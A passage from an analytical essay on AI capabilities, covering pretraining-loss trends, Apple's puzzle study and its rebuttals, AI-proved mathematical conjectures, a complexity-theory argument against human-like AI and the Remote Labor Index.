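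The systems that wrote the rules of ARC-AGI-3 games as programs already did part of this without changing any weights. That worked because the games are deterministic, so a single wrong prediction exposed a mistake in the program. A simulated election would lack that check and would contain the model's existing assumptions about voters. Practising in it could make the model better at persuading simulated voters without correcting a false assumption about real ones. Simulated practice should therefore help most with software and other work that follows fixed rules. For work that depends on how people react, it can help a model learn more from real experience but can't replace that experience.

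### The faster fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures that might seem to show models becoming much better learners. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then:

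loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Perplexity improved by about 2 per cent a year before the change and 14 per cent a year after it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since widened its estimate of the speed-up to between four and ten times, depending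 on how one fits the trend.

The acceleration is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have distorted the earlier part of the curve. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly. The cause may be fairly ordinary. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commenter gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at about the same time as it increased computation.

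None of this measures sample efficiency, because METR's chart plots loss against release date rather than the amount of training data. A larger model, more text, better text and a better learning method would all lower the curve, but only the last would clearly make the model a better learner. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the kind of training that most worries Patel. The omission is large, since OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

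Patel and Han come closer to separating the causes. They trained small models on every combination of yearly data collections and model designs from 2019 to 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. They caution that data quality may matter less for large models, and that new designs helped mainly by making much larger training runs possible. Still, more of the measured gain came from choosing better text than from improving the learner, and people did most of the choosing, as Dupoux and colleagues complain.

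AI may soon do more of the work of finding efficient learning methods. In his 2025 essay, Patel found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher could discover how to learn like a person while lacking a child's ability to learn. That doubt was reasonable at the time, but AI has since solved problems that had defeated mathematicians, even though it still lacks that ability. The search for a more efficient method also meets Patel's own test for tasks that suit current training, because a program can measure how much a small model learns from a fixed set of data, and a company can run that experiment thousands of times. The main uncertainty is whether a method that works in small models would also work in the largest ones, where each attempt is expensive and few companies can afford many.

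## Puzzle failures in 2025 and mathematical proofs in 2026

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that the reasoning models of the time failed completely on simple puzzles once they were large enough. Many critics concluded that the models only imitate reasoning. By December 2026, AI had proved conjectures that mathematicians had worked on for decades. The two results can be reconciled because the puzzles tested whether a model could carry out a long procedure without a mistake, while the proofs required finding an argument that nobody knew.

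### Four puzzles and a collapse

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) wanted problems that models could not solve from memory. They had noticed that models did worse on the 2025 edition of an American school mathematics competition than on the 2024 edition, although people did better. The older questions may have been in the models' training data. So they chose four puzzles with simple rules that testers can enlarge one piece at a time.

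| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks from one peg to another | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

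In River Crossing, an actor may not be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move a stack of n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, then the largest disk to its destination, then the smaller disks on top of it. The same procedure works for any number of disks, but each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2^n − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767.

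The team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models, with and without reasoning, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at every size of puzzle, and a simulator checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote less. The reasoning models often found the solution early, then went on to explore wrong ones. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero on large ones. Claude with reasoning solved the five-disk tower almost every time, but models began to fail at around eight disks.

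Two other findings seemed more damaging. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model wrote less reasoning, although it had plenty of room for more. When the team put the algorithm for two of the puzzles in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, the model still failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches might face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

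"The Illusion of Thinking" draws its best evidence that models depend on familiar patterns from the River Crossing puzzle. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but it failed the River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The paper suggests that the web contains few examples with three or more pairs, so they rarely appeared in the models' training data.

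### Objections to the study

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days. He estimates that each Hanoi move takes 10 tokens. At that rate, Claude's limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks, but 15 disks would need about 330,000, so failures on the largest towers were inevitable. Eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens, however, so the limit does not explain why models failed there. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that they cut their answers short. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

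His second objection invalidates some of the River Crossing scores. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the study counted these cases as failures. The three-pair crossing does have a solution, so Claude's failure on it still counts.

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. Supplying the algorithm may have made no difference because the models already knew it. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so writing the program is weak evidence that a model can reason about new problems.

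Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. On river crossings that have a solution, it did far better than Apple's results suggested. It solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, but struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

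### Small errors and long lists

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer models on nine puzzles. Across all puzzle sizes, GPT-5 Pro solved about 80 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro over 70 per cent, but they too failed on the largest puzzles. Utsho and colleagues argue that real reasoning would get worse gradually as puzzles grow, and that a sudden collapse is a sign of pattern matching.

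That inference does not work when one mistake counts as total failure, because even a small error rate makes a mistake likely over a long task. A model that gets each Hanoi move right 99.5 per cent of the time will finish 86 per cent of five-disk towers, 28 per cent of eight-disk towers and 0.6 per cent of ten-disk towers. A constant error rate therefore explains most of the apparent collapse, but not all of it, since Claude made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10.

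If small errors are the problem, catching them should solve it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a separate call to a model for each move and repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability p and there is one wrong answer to compete with, the vote picks the right move with probability:

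p^k ÷ (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

When p is 0.99 and k is 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a million moves. A 20-disk tower takes 1,048,575 moves, so the system would finish it about a third of the time. Increasing k to 4 raises the success rate to 99 per cent. Their system did finish a 20-disk tower without an error, using a fairly small model with no special reasoning training. People had divided the task into steps beforehand, so the result is evidence about reliable execution and not about planning.

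Voting fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports this problem in Checker Jumping, where models made almost no errors on most moves but were wrong more than half the time on a few. Different models had trouble with different moves, so the moves were not especially hard in themselves. When votes disagreed, the researchers had the model work out the next eight moves instead of one, which often exposed the mistake. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved puzzles with 17 checkers on each side, which take 323 moves, in 80 per cent of runs. The benefit of looking ahead is hard to explain if the model was only recalling moves.

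The closest test of more recent models is in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026), which uses a different puzzle. A model reconstructs a hidden logical formula one term at a time. At each step it receives the terms found so far and 32 new examples. It has to work out what the known terms contribute to each example, remove that, and decide which of 220 possible terms explains the rest. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 found the next term in the runs that finished.

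| Known terms | Sol, no tools | Sol, with code | Opus, no tools | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

With 127 known terms, a step involves roughly 2,000 small calculations. Koplow and colleagues also let a smaller model write a working program and then stopped it from running code. The model still had the program in its context, but when it had to do the calculation in text, it found the next term less than 1 per cent of the time.

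The evidence therefore still supports Apple's narrower finding that language models without tools are unreliable at long, exact procedures and can fail abruptly. They now handle larger problems before failing, and using code largely removes the difficulty. Apple's broader conclusion about barriers to reasoning no longer holds, because Sol had already solved open problems in mathematics when it failed the formula test. Whether some barrier exists in principle is a separate question, which one group has tried to settle with a theorem.

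### A proof about quantum computers

In November 2026, the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its AI system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. The conjecture concerns which problems quantum computers can solve much faster than ordinary ones. Quantum computers can factor large numbers in exponentially fewer steps than any known method for ordinary computers, because the problem contains a hidden repeating pattern. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether such a large advantage was also possible on random inputs, which almost never contain a pattern.

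They turned this into a question about polynomials, which are sums of products of variables. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains the connection, which has three steps:

1. Suppose that a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question about a string of 0s and 1s after looking at the string T times. Its probability of answering "yes" is then a polynomial in the bits of the string. The polynomial multiplies at most 2T bits together in any one term, and its value is always between 0 and 1.
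2. The conjecture says that if such a polynomial varies much from one string to another, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on it, however long the string is.
3. An ordinary computer can therefore read the most influential bit, work out which bit now matters most, and continue. Once no influential bit remains, the polynomial is nearly constant, so the computer can predict the quantum computer's answer without reading the rest.

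PSI gives this example with four bits:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a bit is the average squared change in f when that bit flips. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02, and x₂ has the same influence. The ordinary computer should read x₄ first because it has the largest influence.

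The hard part was proving that influence can't be spread so thinly over a huge number of bits that reading any one of them is useless. An average of a million bits spreads influence thinly, but it hardly varies, so there is little to predict. The proof had to rule out every other polynomial of this kind.

PSI's system ran many copies of an unreleased Anthropic model on the company's own computers. It completed a proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic, accepted it. The company then gave the system related problems, and while working on them it improved the result twice. In the final version, for polynomials that vary by a fixed amount, the largest influence is at least about 1/d⁶, where d is the largest number of bits in any one term.

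When Aaronson wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he had not yet understood the proof himself. He accepted it because Lean had checked it and specialists had read and understood it. The computer check was valuable because an attempted proof in 2019 had turned out to contain an error. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement expresses the conjecture, so people still have to read that part.

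Four of the specialists, Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, had proved a special case in August. They told PSI that the proof draws on several existing lines of research and that "everything is brought together in a rather magical way". They also wrote a clearer account of it. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have found a proof with some more years of work. He does not know how much of the achievement was due to PSI's harness and how much to the model.

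### A proof about waves

On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, and they had a version in Lean the next day. The conjecture, posed in 1991, says roughly that waves can focus intensely only for a short time. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room a needle needs to point in every direction, and mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to study them.

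### Whether the models only match patterns

In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" because they string words together by probability without understanding what they mean. Aaronson (2026) joked about the phrase in the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the hypothesis, which is the most famous conjecture about prime numbers.

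The joke is fair if the objection is that models can solve only problems whose solutions resemble ones they have seen. A model can't copy a proof that nobody has written. The models also can't have been repeating what most experts believed, because some of the results contradicted it. One example is the number of steps needed to multiply two large n-by-n tables of numbers, which grows as n raised to some power. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that this power was 2, but OpenAI proved that it is 9/4.

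Even if the proofs recombine known techniques, as a defender of the objection could reply, mathematicians normally call a new combination that solves an old problem a discovery. PSI acknowledges that its proof builds on the ideas of several mathematicians, but people's proofs also build on earlier ones. Some proofs contain more than recombination. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to a hard problem. In October, OpenAI published a proof of it along with 371 other results. In a message that Aaronson (2026) quotes, she calls the proof's central construction "completely new" and "alien craziness".

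Everything a model does may still be pattern matching in some sense. If so, calling it pattern matching no longer implies a limit on what a model can work out, and that limit was the point of the objection.

These systems must succeed partly by trying many ideas and letting a checker discard the bad ones, but the model also has to propose good steps most of the time. If a proof takes 50 steps and each step has ten plausible options, there are 10^50 combinations, far too many to try.

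Checking helps explain how the same kind of model can prove a major theorem and fail at a children's puzzle. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines of Lean, far longer than any list of moves in Apple's study. The checker could reject a faulty line and the system could try again, so one mistake did not ruin the proof. In the puzzles, a single wrong move meant failure, and the model got no feedback when it made one.

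For the same reason, the proofs are better evidence of ability than of reliability. A system that finds one valid proof in a thousand attempts has still proved the theorem, but that success rate would be unacceptable in work such as accounting. Published proofs also leave out the failures. Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture was missing from OpenAI's October results, since he assumed the company had tried it.

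### What a checker leaves untested

Reasoning at work often starts before anyone has stated the problem, and there is often no program to confirm the answer. It involves choosing a question, judging evidence and noticing that a premise is false, and the proofs are a weaker test of these skills.

People chose the famous conjectures. Aaronson and Ambainis made much of the progress on their conjecture in 2008, when they saw that a puzzle about quantum computers depended on a simple property of polynomials. In *AI is turning math into a science*, Cutts (2026) writes that mathematicians are used to being both telescope and astronomer, and that AI is changing this. In this comparison, somebody still has to decide where to point the telescope. Moshkovitz also leaves the ideas to people, imagining a future that is wonderful for those with "vision/creative ideas that AI could help check and implement".

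Writing a long proof requires a system to choose many smaller questions along the way, such as which intermediate results would be useful. The new construction in the Unique Games proof suggests that models can make these choices imaginatively. This is some evidence that they could also choose worthwhile research topics, but it is weak, because a system soon finds out whether an intermediate result helps with the proof, while a scientist may wait years to learn whether a topic was worth choosing.

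An AI's ability to judge evidence is harder to assess from mathematics, where a valid proof settles the matter. Neuroskeptic (2026) raises this point in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, as a neuroscientist whose field depends on experiments and data. Lean can't check whether a sample was biased or an instrument faulty. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that Lean had checked the mathematics and computer science results in OpenAI's October release, but human experts were still reviewing the one in physics.

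GPT-6 Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence that models can draw conclusions from observations, but its games are deterministic, so a wrong theory soon produces a visible failure. A company that wants to know why its customers are leaving doesn't get such quick and clear feedback on its theories.

The papers that accompany the proofs suggest that models do worse where nothing checks their work. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper almost impossible to read without AI help and its citations often irrelevant. Cutts reports that the written draft of the Riemann proof ran to 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it "slop" and did not publish it. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The systems produced correct steps but not clear explanations, and Lean rewards only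 correctness.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof has to give people insight, so the AI results should not be called proofs. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but a poor test of whether a system can reason, because an argument can be correct and original before anyone else understands it. Their view is also too pessimistic about some of the proofs, since specialists understood PSI's within weeks. AI can also help explain proofs. When Moshkovitz asked Astra for a sensible version of one part of the Unique Games argument, it assembled one from claims scattered across the paper.

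The evidence on false premises is mixed. OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about the difficulty of certain computing problems that many researchers had relied on. Rejecting what experts believed is impressive, but anyone who works on a conjecture knows that it may be false. In ordinary work, the false premise is usually one that nobody has thought to question. For example, a manager might ask why sales fell in March when they only seemed to fall because one shop's figures are missing from the file.

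Some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles were impossible, so they accidentally tested whether models can recognise that a puzzle has no solution. Lawsen writes that models lost marks for correctly recognising this, but he gives no examples of a model doing so. A better version of the experiment would mix possible and impossible crossings, give no hint that any are impossible, and count how often a model answers that no crossing exists.

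## The theorem that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the most formal argument that human-like AI is far off. It presents a proof that no practical method can learn to behave like a person from examples of human behaviour, even perfect examples. It concludes that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. The proof appears to be valid, but it shows only that no practical method can learn every kind of behaviour, which is a much weaker claim than that no practical method can learn human behaviour.

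### Tractable problems and hard ones

Suppose a customer pays $5,000 without saying which of her unpaid bills it is for, and a clerk looks for a set of bills that adds up to exactly that amount. Checking a proposed set is easy, since it takes at most one addition per bill, but finding one is harder. The clerk could try every combination, but each extra bill doubles the number of combinations. With 20 bills there are about a million. With 60, a computer checking a billion a second could need 36 years, and with 100 it could need 40 trillion years.

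Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every case in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, as it can for the bill problem. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The bill problem is NP-hard. Most experts believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time method, an assumption written P ≠ NP.

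Mathematicians usually prove that a new problem is hard by giving a reduction, which is a way to turn any fast method for the new problem into a fast method for a problem they already know is hard.

### An engineer with perfect data

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with something that a person might do in it, and both are strings of 0s and 1s. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies:

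Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that, in a situation drawn from D, the program does something a person might do. B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of human-like ones in situation s, so |B_s| ÷ |B| is the success rate of a program that picks at random. A has to beat that rate by at least ε(n) in situations n bits long. This margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 ÷ n^d for some fixed d.

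This is a very low bar. Suppose a person might show two of eight possible behaviours, so that random choice is right 25 per cent of the time. If the required margin over chance is 1 ÷ n² and situations are 100 bits long, a program only has to be right 25.01 per cent of the time. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program reliably, as long as her chance of success is not negligible.

The other conditions also make her task easier. Her data contain no errors, she may use any learning method, including those not yet invented, and a suitable program is certain to exist. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if her task is intractable, the task of real developers, who have messy data from the internet, must be at least as hard.

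### How the reduction works

The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a supply of n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and a size limit k. The problem is to decide which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. Either some efficient program no longer than k predicts every label, or no program within that limit does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that this problem is intractable, even though the two cases are so far apart.

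Now suppose that somebody had a fast method for Dr. Ingenia's task. They could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Call the strings "situations" and the labels "behaviours", and set K equal to k.
2. Run the learning method on some examples, which produces a program.
3. Test the program on fresh examples. Repeat the learning and testing many times, and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

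The answer is very likely to be right. If a perfect program exists, at least some runs of the learning method will find a program that beats chance. If no program of that length beats chance, the method cannot find one. Every step takes polynomial time, so a fast method for Dr. Ingenia's task would give a fast method for a problem that cannot be solved quickly.

The theorem assumes that no polynomial-time method, even one that makes random choices, can solve NP-hard problems. This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, and most experts accept it. If it holds, no polynomial-time method can take a size limit and examples from any distribution of this form and find a program within the limit that beats chance whenever one exists.

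The size limit narrows the theorem. Hirahara describes his setting as in between "proper" learning, in which the learner's answer must take a prescribed form, and "improper" learning, in which any efficient program will do. If the learner in step 2 could return a program much longer than k, that program might beat chance even though no short one did, and the procedure would then give the wrong answer. The reduction therefore doesn't apply to a developer who accepts a much larger model than the task needs.

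### Human behaviour or any behaviour at all

Step 1 has a more basic problem, which is that the strings and labels in Perfect-vs-Chance have nothing to do with people. This is the main objection in Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof allows D to be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, and their appendix assumes a method that learns "regardless of the distribution".

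A developer needs only a method that works on human behaviour. Such a method might fail completely on Hirahara's strings, and then it would not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence would create no contradiction. Guerzhoy agrees that the proof can work if D can be anything, but then it shows only that some functions are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

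This also undermines the argument from ideal conditions. Although perfect data and a low standard for success make the engineer's task easier than the real one, Van Rooij and colleagues also require her method to work for every distribution, which makes the task far harder. The theorem therefore doesn't set a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

Human behaviour has regularities. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes they respond to consist of objects with parts. A learner can exploit such regularities if it has a suitable inductive bias, meaning a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others. Guerzhoy's example is the convolutional network, which looks for the same small features everywhere in a picture. It learns quickly from photographs, though it would be a poor choice for arbitrary strings.

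Children also learn to behave like the people around them, and from far less data than a language model gets. If the theorem is right, they can't be using a method that works on every distribution, so they must start with biases that suit human behaviour. The proof doesn't rule out giving a machine biases that are good enough.

In 2012, a neural network learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image recognition. Guerzhoy also applies the proof's reasoning to this task. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet" leaves the structure of the proof unchanged, so it would show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable.

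The theorem concerns how difficulty grows as situations get longer, so success with pictures of one size does not contradict it. But people also deal only with situations of limited size. Van Rooij and colleagues describe human abilities as unbounded in principle, yet working lives are finite, and an AI that matched people over the length of a career would be enough for any employer.

### The worst case and the usual case

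NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It means that no fast method solves every instance of a problem, but a fast method may still solve nearly all the instances that people meet. For the clerk's 60 unpaid bills, for example, a computer can avoid trying every combination by going through the bills one at a time and keeping a list of all the totals up to $5,000 that it can make so far. Counted in cents, there are at most 500,000 such totals, so the job takes about 30 million steps, which a computer can do in well under a second. The hard instances with 60 bills involve amounts of around 18 digits, far more than any customer owes.

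Training a neural network is NP-hard in the worst case. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about a network with just two hidden units and one output unit. Deciding whether any weights would make this network classify a set of examples correctly is NP-complete, and therefore NP-hard. Developers still train networks with many billions of weights. They look for weights that work well, not perfect ones, and their data are unlike the examples that make the problem hard.

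Protein folding has a similar history. Predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence is NP-hard in general, but AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of natural proteins very well. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* explains that natural proteins are a tiny, highly structured subset of the possible ones, with a few thousand families of folds, and describes predicting their shapes as a big problem rather than a hard one.

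The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* concludes that complexity theory is of no practical use for working out the bounds on AI or human abilities, because its results are mostly about fully general methods as problems grow without limit. That goes too far, since the security of online banking relies on some problems being hard in the cases that occur in practice. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues nearly the opposite, that computational hardness is a better foundation than vague ideas of intelligence for judging what AI can and can't do. He has a point about claims that a superintelligent machine could solve anything. But hard problems are hard for people too, so hardness doesn't separate people from machines.

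### The authors' answer

Van Rooij and colleagues expect readers to object that existing systems already seem human-like. They answer that these systems are "decoys", which look human in casual tests but fail in rigorous ones. They cite studies in which models did well on a language or perception task until researchers tested them more severely. By their account, a system's errors can't be kept small, and it will still be wrong in exponentially many situations however much it improves.

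Many models from 2023 did fail such tests, but the evidence for this is the test results. The theorem adds nothing unless it applies to human behaviour. The answer also makes the claim very hard to refute, because it implies that anyone who finds a system human-like has not tested it hard enough.

Being wrong in exponentially many situations is also a much less serious failing than it sounds. There are about 10^30 possible strings of 100 bits, so a program that was right for 99 per cent of them would be wrong for about 10^28. It would still easily pass the theorem's test, which depends on how often the program is right, not on how many different mistakes it could make.

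Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard, which is hard to believe. Suppose a behaviour is a typed reply of 100 characters. Almost every random string of that length is gibberish, so the probability of producing a passable reply by chance is practically zero, and a chatbot that managed one time in a hundred would do far better than chance. Strictly speaking, no finite set of tests can show whether a system meets a standard about unlimited growth, so the performance of today's systems can neither confirm nor refute the theorem's relevance.

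They also reject the idea of building a mind in pieces, such as language first and planning later. If developers could make and join all the pieces in a reasonable time, they would have a tractable way to make the whole, which the theorem supposedly rules out. This objection has the same gap as the main argument.

Their argument is stronger against the claim that general AI is inevitable. Nobody has proved that claim, and Guerzhoy agrees with them on this. But they require anyone who makes it to produce a tractable procedure that provably succeeds. For other engineering forecasts, such as that batteries will get cheaper, we ask only for good evidence.

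Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. Guerzhoy added an argument from evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026). Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either P = NP or people are the result of an exponentially unlikely accident. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt P ≠ NP, which is widely believed but unproven, than believe in the accident.

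The argument from evolution counts against the broader claim by van Rooij and colleagues that there is "just no way" to automate the creation of minds. It doesn't affect the theorem itself, because evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour. It also doesn't show that minds can be created quickly, since evolution had billions of years and a whole planet.

### What a proof about people would need

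As it stands, the theorem places no limit on real systems. Establishing a limit would require proving that human behaviour in particular is hard to learn. Guerzhoy points out that such a proof needs a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has.

Even with a definition, a proof of intractability would have to cover a whole family of distributions, such as the behaviour of all the human communities that could exist. If it covered only one fixed distribution, and some program captured that distribution, then a fast method would exist that ignores the data and prints the program. Nobody knows what the program is, but complexity theory doesn't count the work of finding it. The proof would also have to show that the hard distributions in the family are typical, not just possible.

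The next requirement is a reduction from a problem that is hard in typical cases. Showing that a task seems to need brute force is not enough. A comment on *The Subset Parity Learning Problem* makes this point about finding a small circuit that fits a set of inputs and outputs, which seems to require searching through all the candidates. The commenter thinks the task is probably hard but sees no straightforward way to prove it.

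Some things people do are almost certainly hard to learn by watching. Suppose an employee labels strings of 0s and 1s by whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions is odd or even, and deliberately gets a tenth of the labels wrong. She can do this easily with a pencil, but as far as anyone knows, working out the positions from her labels is so hard that cryptographers have designed codes around it. Guerzhoy gives a more extreme example, the one-time pad, which is a code with a random key as long as the message. No learner could predict the coded messages without the key, but he doesn't consider this a natural or interesting problem. An AI that had the key could encode messages as well as a person does.

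A useful proof would have to concern behaviour that people produce easily, that no learner can pick up from examples, and that matters in ordinary work. Secret codes meet the first two conditions but not the third. People learn most skills that matter at work from each other, through explanations and worked steps as well as finished results. Guerzhoy notes that including the intermediate steps in the data may make learning easier.

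Finally, a general AI has to do people's work but doesn't have to behave like them. Dr. Ingenia's program gets credit only for things a person might do, so it could lose marks for proving a theorem that no mathematician had been able to prove. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers whether or not a person would have reached them the same way. Even a proof that imitating people is intractable would not show that machines can't learn to do the same work by other means.

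## Freelance projects and office tasks judged by human standards

It is easier to test whether machines can do people's work than to prove that they can or cannot. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly for paying clients, and measures how often a client would accept the result. The highest success rate rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 15.8 per cent by July 2026. That autumn, the research group Epoch AI tested leading models on its own office work, and none reliably met its standard for employees.

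### 240 projects and a reasonable client

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes an index of 240 projects that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, built with the data company Scale AI. They collected 550 samples of past work from 358 freelancers, added some from elsewhere and selected the projects from these. The projects cover 23 of the 64 fields on the freelance platform Upwork, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each consists of a brief, the client's files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but the largest took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

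An agent receives the brief and the files, may not ask questions, and hands in its work. Three people then judge whether the work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's version, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. If the professional's version has small flaws, the judges forgive similar ones in the AI's. A project passes if the majority approves it, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

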